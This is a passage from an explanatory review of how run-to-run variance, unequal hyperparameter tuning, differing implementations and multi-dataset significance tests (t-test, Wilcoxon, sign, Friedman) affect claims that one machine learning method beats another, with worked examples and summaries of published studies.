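The difference depends on whether models from different splits make the same mistakes. Two test sets from 80/20 splits share about a fifth of their examples on average. If both models fail on the same shared examples, their scores have a correlation of about 0.2. If the models vary from one training set to the next, they often fail on different examples, and the correlation is lower. Eve and colleagues estimate the correlation between scores by multiplying the test fraction by the correlation between the two models' errors on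 shared examples, and call the result the redundancy. A researcher can compute it after three splits to judge whether more are worth running. Across 36 combinations of network, training size and metric on the scans, the rank correlation between redundancy and gain was −0.90.

Retraining with new seeds on one fixed split is a weaker substitute for repeated splitting. It averages out the mistakes specific to one run, but every run is still tested on the same examples, some of which are hard for any model. Repeated splitting makes the average more accurate, but it doesn't give the researcher a reliable measure of how accurate that average is. Twenty splits gave the correct order of two algorithms more often than one split did, but a significance test within a single cross-validation detected the difference far less often, and extra splits did not improve its detection rate.

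### Varying everything at once

Bouthillier and colleagues measured these sources in the most detail, using five tasks: labelling small photographs, marking the outlines of objects in images, judging the sentiment of sentences, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of variation in training, including the data sample, the starting weights and the order of the examples, they trained 200 times, randomising that source each time and keeping everything else fixed. They also repeated the tuning 20 times with each of three search methods, with 200 trials per search.

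Redrawing the data caused the most variation, as the first section described. On the three classification tasks, the resulting spread was close to √(p(1−p)/n), the standard deviation expected when a model with accuracy p is tested on n examples. Much of the variation attributed to data therefore came from the limited size of the test set. The total variation was about as large as the typical gap between one published record and the next.

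Bouthillier and colleagues then asked how to estimate an algorithm's average performance with a reasonable amount of computing. Their ideal estimator repeats the whole procedure for each result, with a new data split, new random choices and a new round of tuning. Their faster estimator tunes once and reuses the same hyperparameters in every run. For 100 results, the ideal estimator took 1,070 hours of computing and the faster one took 21 hours, a 51-fold reduction.

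The precision of the lower-compute version depends on what else the researcher varies. When only the starting weights varied, 100 runs were never more precise than about two results from the ideal estimator. When only the data splits varied, 100 runs were as precise as two to ten ideal results. When everything except the tuning varied, they were as precise as two to a hundred, depending on the task. All three versions use the same amount of compute.

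Varying more factors between runs makes their average more precise because the results are less correlated. Suppose that redrawing the training data adds 4 to the variance of each score and redrawing the weights adds 1, though real contributions don't add up so simply. Ten runs on one training set differ from each other with a variance of only 1, so they look consistent. But all ten share the effect of that training set, so their average has a variance of 4 + 1/10 = 4.1 around the algorithm's true performance. If each run also had a new training set, the individual scores would have a variance of 5, but their average would have a variance of only 5/10 = 0.5. In practice the new training sets come from the same dataset, so some correlation remains.

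The team's five seeds are the first kind of experiment, so running 50 would hardly bring the average closer to the algorithm's true performance.

### When to declare a winner

Bouthillier and colleagues also used the variances they had measured to simulate three rules for deciding that A is better than B. Two rules require A's lead to exceed a threshold based on typical published improvements, which came to about twice the standard deviation σ of a single result. The third rule uses P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher than B when both run once on the same data split. A researcher estimates this probability as the share of wins for A over many paired runs, and concludes that A is better if the confidence interval for the probability lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75.

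A false positive here means declaring A better when it is not, and a false negative means failing to declare A better when it truly beats B in at least 75% of runs.

| Decision rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, lead above the threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs each, lead above the threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| P(A > B), from 50 paired runs | about 5% | about 30% |

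The main problem in the second row is the threshold, not averaging. If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 2σ means that A wins about 92% of runs. An algorithm that wins 80% of runs has a true lead of only 1.2σ, so a precise average correctly places it below the threshold. Bouthillier and colleagues agree that the threshold is the main problem, and that a t-test controls misses better because it adjusts the threshold to the variance and the number of runs.

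Their own rule also has weaknesses. Only the upper end of the interval must exceed 0.75, so a wide interval makes that condition easier to meet. P(A > B) ignores the size of the lead, so an advantage of 0.02 points would pass if scores varied by only 0.01. It also depends on the size of the test set, because a larger one reduces the noise in both scores and lets the better algorithm win more often.

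The algorithm that wins more often can have the lower average score. When Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict ratings from 3,000 Yelp reviews, XLM-RoBERTa won on roughly 70% to 85% of single splits. But it sometimes failed to learn and scored very badly, so BERT had a slightly higher mean. A user who can train several times and discard failures might reasonably choose XLM-RoBERTa, while one who can train only once may prefer BERT. The team should choose its estimand, the mean or the probability of winning, before looking at the results.

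### Do lucky seeds produce better models?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that training the same standard image classifier twice gives two models of nearly the same quality, although the studies so far might suggest otherwise. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 10,000 test images, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

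Jordan then split the test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better models, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The seeds influenced which borderline images a network got right, but had almost no effect on how many it would get right in a large enough sample.

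This makes it possible to estimate how much models truly differ. For each test image i, let v_i be the variance across runs of the event that the network gets it wrong. If mistakes on different images are unrelated, the variance of the error rate on n images is the sum of the v_i divided by n². Any variance above that amount indicates a real difference in quality:

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ v_i]

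On CIFAR-10, unrelated mistakes would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess implies that the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.033 points. The same method gives very different answers in other settings:

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.149 | 0.033 |
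| CIFAR-10, 4 passes through the data | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned on the same task | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Real differences also appear when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a true standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test images and 0.257 percentage points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

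Jordan's argument is convincing for fully trained networks on familiar data, and it fits the finding by Bouthillier and colleagues that test-set size explains much of the variation. It doesn't make small leads more trustworthy, because test-set noise can reverse a comparison whether or not the models truly differ. Its main practical implication is that picking the best of many seeds is pointless in such cases, and a larger test set helps more. Jordan also kept the training set fixed, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a new training set would change the models.

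The result also does not extend to every kind of network. Reimers and Gurevych found more significant differences between identical methods than chance would explain. Their test already allows for noise from the test examples, so the excess suggests that some seeds produced better models than others. A researcher who has kept the predictions from repeated runs can use Jordan's formula to find out whether the same is true of their own models.

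### Where single runs mislead most

Run-to-run variation is hard to guess in advance. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained three image networks on three datasets, 50 times each. The standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points, and both extremes came from the same network on different datasets. An error estimate from one paper may therefore be badly wrong for another. Huang also tried to make comparisons more precise without extra runs, by adjusting each final score for how training had gone early on. This narrowed eight of nine confidence intervals by at most 8.8% when each network had 50 runs, but widened all nine when each had ten.

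A single run on a small training set can be very unreliable. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict both a number and the uncertainty of that prediction. They drew 50 training sets at each of nine sizes from six datasets. In the worst case, on the Seoul Bike dataset, only 5.9% of single runs came within 10% of the average over all runs. More training data did not always make the results more consistent. On another dataset, one type of network's variance across runs peaked at 500 training examples, while other types became steadily more consistent as the training set grew. A single run can therefore be adequate for one method in a comparison but not for another.

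A standard deviation can also hide rare failures. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and found that the scores often did not follow a bell curve. Networks that forecast time series had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers. An experiment with three or five seeds will usually miss a failure that occurs in one run out of fifty.

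In some fields the metric adds noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines metrics for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break down a language model's internal activity into separate, interpretable features. Nobody knows the correct features, so researchers compare autoencoders on indirect metrics, some of which involve random choices. Chanin scored one unchanged autoencoder five times on each metric. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, two single scores must differ by about 3.9s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. This threshold was less than 0.01 for the most stable metrics, on scores of around 0.8, but 0.083 for one setting of targeted probe perturbation, where the average score was only 0.094.

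Chanin then trained four variants of one autoencoder design with three seeds each. On nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant won with each seed. If the variants were equally good, this would happen 3/8 of the time, or on about 13 of 34 independent metrics. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven metrics, and four of those measured how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs its input, not whether its features are interpretable.

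### Reinforcement learning with a handful of runs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a video game. Its early random choices affect which situations it encounters and therefore what data it learns from, so results vary widely between runs. Runs also take a lot of computing. Five runs on each of some 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and most papers report between three and ten runs.

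*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how much chance affects results on a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows only two to three hours of play per game. Researchers usually summarise results on it by the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. They concluded that estimating the median with acceptable uncertainty takes 50 to 100 runs. Even when they compared two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, the medians could differ by 20%.

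The median of a few runs is also biased. For one algorithm, using five runs instead of 100 raised the expected median by 0.03, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Its true advantage over another algorithm was only about 0.08. The size and direction of this bias differ between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel out when they are compared.

Since 100 runs are rarely practical, Agarwal and colleagues recommend ways to make better use of fewer runs. They replace the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. It uses more of the data than the median and is less sensitive to extreme scores than the ordinary mean. To estimate uncertainty, they repeatedly resample the runs with replacement within each game, recompute the summary each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95%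 of the values. These intervals were reliable from about ten runs, but too narrow with three. The 26 games stay fixed throughout, so the intervals don't cover uncertainty about performance on other games.

Applying these tools to published results weakened many claims. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how likely each algorithm was to beat the one it had supposedly improved on, in a single run on a randomly chosen game. For several of the claimed improvements, this probability was only 50% to 70%.

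Some disagreements came from how algorithms were scored, not from the number of runs. Most researchers score an algorithm by its performance at the end of training, but some had reported its highest score during training. By that more generous measure, an older algorithm, DER, scored far above the published result of CURL, a newer one that had appeared to beat it. When Agarwal and colleagues measured both in the same way, DER was ahead.

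## Would different tuning or a different implementation change the winner?

The team tuned A more than B and used a single codebase, so A's lead of 0.8 points may not hold with different tuning or code. A method given more trials (training runs, each with one choice of hyperparameters) will usually reach a higher score even if it is no better. A claim that A beats B is therefore incomplete until the researchers state the range of hyperparameters they searched, how many trials they ran and how they chose the final setting.

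### How the winner depends on the number of trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose that researchers report a method's expected best score for every number of trials up to the number they ran. Their formula assumes random search, which draws each setting independently from the chosen range. Let V be the score of one trial on the held-out data used for tuning. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n scores are below v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

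E[best of n] = Σ_v v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

Suppose A scores 92 in 10% of the settings in its range and 85 in the others, while B scores 89 everywhere. All n trials of A miss the good settings with probability 0.9^n, so A's expected best is

85 × 0.9^n + 92 × (1 − 0.9^n) = 92 − 7 × 0.9^n

A's average score is 85.7 after one trial, 88.99 after eight and 89.29 after nine, so B leads on average up to eight trials and A leads from nine. A researcher who cares about the probability of winning rather than the average would prefer A from seven trials, when its chance of having found a good setting reaches 52%.

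The 10% figure depends on the search range as much as on the algorithm. If the researchers use rough knowledge of the good settings to narrow the range until 30% of it works, A leads from three trials onward. If their range leaves out the good settings, A never scores above 85. The selection rule also matters, because every score contains noise and the highest of many noisy scores is too high on average. Choosing settings by test score therefore inflates the result more for the method with more trials.

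Unequal tuning budgets can create a lead even without that mistake. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the accuracy of each follows a bell curve across settings, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On average, the best of 40 settings is 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. If the team tried 40 settings for A and five for B, A would lead by about 0.8 points on average, which is as large as the lead in the team's paper.

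Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real comparisons. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple linear method, and a convolutional neural network on a task of rating the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the network was ahead with more. They also compared three ways of feeding word representations into a classifier. The simplest was best with under two hours of computing, a second was best between about six hours and a day, and the most computationally demanding was best with ten days. None of the 50 papers they randomly chose from a 2018 language-processing conference reported every item they recommend reporting. They cite *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) as an example of how much tuning alone can achieve.

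The curve is easy to compute from trials that researchers have already run, but the original estimate is slightly biased. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that it tends to be too low. The formula treats the recorded scores as the whole distribution, which amounts to drawing n of them with replacement. With 50 recorded trials and n = 50, this misses the best recorded score 36% of the time. Averaging the best score over all sets of n different trials removes the bias. Neither version works for manual tuning, where each choice depends on the results so far.

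### How the search range can reverse a result

The best-documented reversals concern optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights a small step along the gradient, the direction that reduces the error fastest. Momentum combines the current gradient with earlier ones. Adam also scales the step separately for each weight:

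step = α × m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, and v is a running average of the squared gradient. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and most researchers leave it at 10⁻⁸. In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam produced less accurate models than SGD on every task they tried.

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that Adam should never do worse than SGD or momentum if all its hyperparameters are tuned thoroughly, because it can imitate both. When ε is much larger than √v, the denominator in Adam's update is almost the same for every weight, and the step becomes (α/ε) × m, which is momentum. Switching off the memory of earlier gradients then gives SGD.

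Wilson and colleagues tuned the learning rate and its schedule but left ε at the default. Choi and colleagues got the same result when they ran the same code with the same search. When they also tuned ε and the momentum setting, Adam, SGD and two other optimizers reached nearly identical test errors. They then repeated part of a 2019 benchmark in which Schneider and colleagues had tuned only the learning rate, and SGD was slightly ahead of Adam for a language model trained on *War and Peace*. When Choi and colleagues tuned every hyperparameter, Adam did better than momentum, and momentum did better than SGD.

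The best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so a search that includes ε contains many more bad settings, and someone who can run only five trials may do better with the default. Choi and colleagues ran tens to hundreds of trials per task, after preliminary runs to choose the ranges. They suggest treating "Adam with ε at its default" and "Adam with ε tuned" as two different optimizers. The results then no longer contradict each other, since Wilson and colleagues found a weakness of Adam with the default ε, and the new experiments tested Adam with ε tuned.

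Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a general argument from this case in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. They trained the same image classifier with both search ranges and could reasonably conclude from one that SGD beats Adam, and from the other that it does not, with confidence intervals that looked convincing each time. A significance test doesn't prevent this because it treats the search range as fixed, and researchers don't draw their ranges at random from any known distribution.

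To say when a conclusion is safe, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that wants to mislead the reader. The demon can run any searches it likes, with any ranges, and delete the results it dislikes, but its average running time must not exceed t. Write B p for "the reader concludes p" and ◇_t for "the demon can bring it about within time t". A way of drawing conclusions is safe if

¬(◇_t B p ∧ ◇_t B ¬p)

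The demon must not be able to obtain both a conclusion and its opposite. A sceptical reader can always meet this condition by accepting a conclusion only if the demon could not have produced evidence for its opposite, but it is hard to check what the demon could have done.

Their practical defence uses random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it. The proof assumes that no setting is more than e^γ times as probable under one permitted search distribution as under another. The defence then works if

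R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

Suppose the factor e^γ is 2, each group has ten trials, and the demon can run 1,000 trials. The researcher then needs 320 groups, or 3,200 trials, which is more than the demon has. This requirement grows only with the square root of the demon's number of trials, t, so the researcher needs fewer trials than the demon once t exceeds 10,240. Few researchers who train large networks could afford even 3,200 trials.

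The assumption about search distributions limits the theorem even more. If one permitted search varies ε and another fixes it at the default, some settings are possible in one and impossible in the other, so no finite γ exists. The theorem therefore applies only when researchers agree on the range of settings and differ in how they weight its parts, which means it doesn't cover the disagreement that motivated it.

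Cooper and colleagues tested a relaxed version of the defence on their image classifier. They ran 200 trials per optimizer, repeatedly drew 11 results and took a majority vote each time. About 79% of the votes went against the claim that SGD beats Adam, which meets a 75% agreement threshold but not an 80% one. The defence protects only against inconsistent conclusions, and a consistent conclusion can still be wrong. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) repeats the advice to state how the search range was chosen, and describes this kind of protection as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding brittle findings.

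### What equal tuning left of claimed speed-ups

After 2019, the standard baseline for new optimizers became AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay (shrinking the weights towards zero) separately from the gradient update. Papers on new optimizers for language models typically claimed training speeds 1.4 to 2 times that of AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten of these optimizers with AdamW, tuning AdamW just as carefully as the others.

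They started from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper. They then varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that improved the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. For models above about 0.5 billion weights, they predicted good settings from the pattern at smaller sizes. To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of training data and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match a rival's loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion words and word fragments to match a rival that used 10 billion, the rival's speed-up is 1.4.

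| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | Found, models up to 0.5 billion weights | Found, 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain | not tested |
| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |

Wen and colleagues found that no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Earlier papers had claimed larger speed-ups, and much of the difference came from their weak baselines. Many had used AdamW with the training recipe of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim was the closest to what Wen and colleagues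 found.

Giving every optimizer the same settings is unfair because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. The ranking of two optimizers can also change several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so a researcher who compares them halfway through may pick the eventual loser.

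Careful tuning has not ended the disagreements. In another 2025 comparison, Semenov and colleagues found that Mars beats Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text that the model processes between weight updates. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and Mars is designed to reduce that noise. If this explanation is right, each ranking holds for its own range of batch sizes, and which one applies may depend on how many processors a user has.

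A public competition called AlgoPerf fixed the tuning rules in advance. Its organisers argued in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) that progress had stalled for lack of a convincing way to compare training methods. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 18 entries. Each entry had to reach a target score on eight tasks as fast as possible on identical hardware. Entrants did not tune by hand for each task. The competition also used slightly altered versions of the tasks, to penalise methods that worked only on the published ones.

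Under one set of competition rules, entrants supplied a single search range for all tasks. The organisers drew five settings from it, kept the fastest, repeated this five times and took the median. An entry based on the Shampoo optimizer won, training about 28% faster on average than a well-tuned relative of AdamW. Under the other rules, an entry had no hyperparameters left to set, and any time it spent tuning itself counted as training time. Schedule-Free AdamW won with a gain of about 8% and was the only entry to beat the baseline. It would have come eighth under the first set of rules. These gains are smaller than the usual claims, but they are more credible because nobody could give the baseline less tuning than the rules allowed.

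### Re-testing many modifications in one codebase

Implementation can matter as much as tuning. Sophia's inventors tuned the learning rate of their baseline, AdamW, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data. According to Wen and colleagues, this made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it is with proper shuffling.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) examined this problem for the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. Researchers had proposed many improvements to it, but few were widely used. Narang and colleagues rebuilt a large number of them in a single codebase at Google. They kept the tasks, training data and hyperparameters the same, and kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation close to that of a standard Transformer with 223 million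 weights. They used a different optimizer for two groups of variants that did much better with it.

Of the 51 variants in their main results, 15 reached a lower final loss than the standard Transformer on the text used for initial training. Some gains were tiny. One variant lowered the loss by 0.004, less than the standard deviation of 0.005 across five shorter runs of the standard model. Several of the clearer winners used many more weights or ran more slowly. Most of the others were either small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple function a network applies between layers), or variants that their inventors had developed in the same codebase.

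The success of variants developed in the codebase used for this test suggests that implementation matters, but coding errors are not the only possible reason. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Another explanation is that inventors adjust a method until it works with their own codebase's settings, which would have favoured the variants developed in this one.

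Poor tuning could also explain the failures. Narang and colleagues tested this for one modification, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. Only two improved on the first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. They also argue that if the fixed settings had been the problem, a few modifications should have happened to suit them, yet very few did better. But that result could also occur if the settings were the problem. If every modification helped in 10% of settings, about five of the 51 would help under a single fixed setting, and a later study reports that Narang and colleagues found about five meaningful improvements.

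That study, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 other modifications, most of them newer, in models with 1.2 billion weights. All the models had the same data and training recipe. The outcome was average accuracy on 12 language tasks. Three runs of the unmodified model had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Compared with this spread, six modifications seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. After dividing the 5% significance threshold by 19 to allow for the number of tests, Zhao and colleagues count two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm. HybridNorm then failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of three seeds.

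Even two may be too many, because the test treats the standard deviation from three runs as exactly known. A t-test that allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation gives p-values of about 0.06 for the Softpick run and 0.11 for the HybridNorm run, before any correction for multiple tests. Three Softpick runs compared with three baseline runs give stronger evidence (p = 0.005), but multiplying by 19 to correct for multiple tests raises this to 0.10.

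The negative results are uncertain too. Seven modifications that had beaten the baseline at 1.2 billion weights completed training at 3 billion, and all seven beat it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They were all compared with a single baseline run, so if that run scored unusually low, all seven would look better than they are. However, even the smallest gain, 0.9 points, is more than four times the spread at 1.2 billion weights. A shared codebase can also change the method being tested. For a modification called HyperConnections, the codebase allowed only part of the original design. The reduced version scored two points below the baseline, which is weak evidence about the full design.

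### One algorithm in several codebases

The studies of Transformers put many methods into one codebase. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) instead compared three public implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, with the same hyperparameters. TRPO learns to control simulated robots, here HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the score rewards fast, stable movement. Each figure below is an average over five seeds with its standard error. The last row shows PPO, a newer algorithm, for comparison.

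| Algorithm and codebase | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2201 ± 323 | 2790 ± 62 |

On HalfCheetah, a researcher who compared PPO with the original TRPO code would find no clear difference, while one who used OpenAI's version of TRPO would report a tenfold improvement. On Hopper, PPO looks far better than rllab's version of TRPO and about equal to the other two. No version is the worst on both robots, since OpenAI's has the lowest TRPO score on HalfCheetah and the highest on Hopper.

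The list of shared hyperparameters omitted some differences between the implementations, such as the optimizer for a secondary network that predicts future rewards. Listed settings also had large effects. When Henderson and colleagues changed the two layers of PPO's control network from 64 units each to 400 and 300, its HalfCheetah score fell from 2201 to −1180. They recommend that anyone reimplementing an older method for a comparison first check that it reaches its originally published score. This catches a broken baseline, but it can't show whether a new method would keep its lead in someone else's code. To test that, Narang and colleagues recommend trying every proposed modification in several unrelated codebases.

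### Is ease of tuning part of a method's merit?

Someone whose method loses after its rivals get more tuning can reply that needing little tuning is an advantage. Narang and colleagues defend their fixed settings similarly, arguing that a truly useful improvement should be "reasonably hyperparameter-agnostic". The reply is reasonable because most users have limited time and computing power, but it changes the estimand, and the studies above use at least four different estimands.

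| Estimand | Question it answers | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Score at settings chosen for the standard method | Does A help someone who swaps it in without retuning? | Narang and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues |
| Expected best result after n trials | Which method suits someone who can afford n trials? | Dodge and colleagues; AlgoPerf's five-trial rules, approximately |
| Time to a target, including all tuning | Which method is fastest without outside help? | AlgoPerf's self-tuning rules |
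| Result after near-exhaustive tuning | Which method can do best? | Choi and colleagues; Wen and colleagues |

The reply uses the expected best result after n trials, with a small n. In the example with scores of 92, 85 and 89, B is the better choice for someone with five trials and A for someone with 50. These answers are compatible, and a paper can give both by plotting the expected best result against n.

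A test at fixed settings measures whether a method works at settings that suit its rival, which matters to a company with an established training recipe but much less to someone starting from nothing. It does not measure ease of tuning, although people often defend it on that ground. Lion, for example, might work well over a wide range of weight decays around 0.6 and still look poor at AdamW's 0.1.

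Ease of tuning also depends on what people already know. Choi and colleagues note that search ranges reflect the field's experience. Thousands of researchers have used Adam, so a newcomer can find a good learning rate for it in a few trials. With a new optimizer, the inventor may be the only person who knows where to search. A comparison with few tuning trials will tend to favour the older method if outsiders choose the ranges, and the new one if its inventor does. AlgoPerf reduces this problem by making every entrant commit to one range for all tasks, which rewards methods whose good settings are similar across tasks.

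The team's unequal tuning budgets are still a problem, because their result estimates A's best score after many trials minus B's best score after a few, and no user needs to know that difference. To find out whether A is better or merely better tuned, the team could fix a search range for each method in advance, run 40 random trials of each, and plot the expected best score for every budget from 1 to 40 trials. Repeating the comparison in a second codebase would give only two observations of the implementation's effect, but if B won there, readers would know that A's lead depends on the code.

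## How are results on several datasets combined into one conclusion?

Equal tuning and a second codebase would give the team a fair comparison on each dataset, but they would still need to combine the results into one conclusion. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, proposed a way to do this that many researchers still follow. Demšar had read five years of papers from a leading conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning. Between a quarter and a half of the papers that compared methods used some statistical procedure for the overall comparison, and nearly all the significance tests were t-tests on pairs of methods.

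### One dataset, one observation

Demšar reduces each dataset to a single number, A's average score minus B's. The sample size is then the number of datasets, however many splits, seeds or test examples each number averages over.

Demšar's tests avoid the problem of correlated splits because they don't need a separate estimate of the noise within each dataset. They use the variation in algorithm A's lead across datasets, which already includes that noise. But the datasets must be independent and representative of the population the claim is about. The tests also give equal weight to a dataset with 100 examples and one with 100,000.

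Some researchers count only the datasets on which A's win or loss is statistically significant. Demšar argues against this with an example. Suppose A beats B on each of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. Chance could explain any one of these wins, but not all 1,000, yet a researcher who counts only significant wins would count none of them.

### Three tests of the same ten leads

Suppose a larger study measures A's lead over B on ten datasets, in percentage points:

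+1.2, +0.9, +0.7, +1.5, +0.4, +0.3, +0.2, −0.1, −0.6, +0.8

A wins on eight datasets, and its mean lead is 0.53 points. The paired t-test divides this mean by its standard error. The leads have a standard deviation of 0.62, so the standard error is 0.62/√10, or about 0.20, and the ratio is 2.69. If the true mean were zero, a ratio at least this far from zero would occur about 2.5% of the time.

The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which Demšar recommends for two methods, replaces the leads with ranks:

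1. Sort the leads by size, ignoring their signs, and number them from 1 (the 0.1) to 10 (the 1.5).
2. Add up the ranks of A's losses. These are 1 and 5, which makes 6. The ranks of its wins add up to 49.
3. Calculate how often chance would produce a sum as small as 6. If each sign were a coin flip, there would be 1,024 equally likely patterns of signs, and 14 of them would give A's losses a sum of 6 or less. Another 14 would do the same for B's losses, so p is 28/1,024, or 0.027.

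The sign test only counts wins. Ten coin flips split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time.

The table also shows what happens if one lead changes.

| Test | Null hypothesis | p for the ten leads | p if the best win is 6.0, not 1.5 | p if the worst loss is 6.0, not 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The mean lead over all datasets is zero | 0.025 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Wilcoxon | The leads are spread symmetrically around zero | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
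| Sign test | A is as likely to win as to lose | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Increasing A's largest win raises its mean lead but weakens the t-test's evidence, because one extreme lead increases the estimated standard error proportionally more than the mean. The Wilcoxon result doesn't change, since the largest lead still has rank 10. Increasing A's worst loss lowers its mean lead to −0.01 points, although A still wins on eight datasets. As with repeated runs on one dataset, the conclusion then depends on whether the user cares about the average or about how often A wins.

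Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon test to the t-test for two reasons. A one-point lead may mean different things on an easy dataset and a hard one, which makes average leads difficult to interpret, and with fewer than about 30 datasets the t-test needs leads that follow a bell curve. In experiments that repeatedly drew ten datasets from a collection of 40, the Wilcoxon test almost always gave lower p-values than the t-test. This is weak evidence that it is more accurate, because nobody knew which method was truly better on these datasets, and a test that rejects too often also gives low p-values. The Wilcoxon test assumes that the leads are distributed symmetrically. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) points out that the test's p-values are wrong if they are not, and that researchers rarely check.

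### More than two methods

Testing every pair of methods at the 5% level produces false positives simply because there are many pairs. For several methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, followed by comparisons of individual pairs if it finds a difference. It ranks the k methods on each of N datasets, gives the best one rank 1, and averages each method's ranks. If R_j is the average rank of method j, the test statistic is

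χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4]

This statistic is zero when all the average ranks are equal and grows as they differ more. Demšar compares four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. The average ranks were 3.14 for the default version, 2.89 and 2.00 for two versions that each tuned a different hyperparameter, and 1.96 for the version that tuned both. The statistic is 9.28, which is large enough to reject the hypothesis that all four versions are equivalent.

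The Nemenyi test then compares every pair. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

CD = q √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

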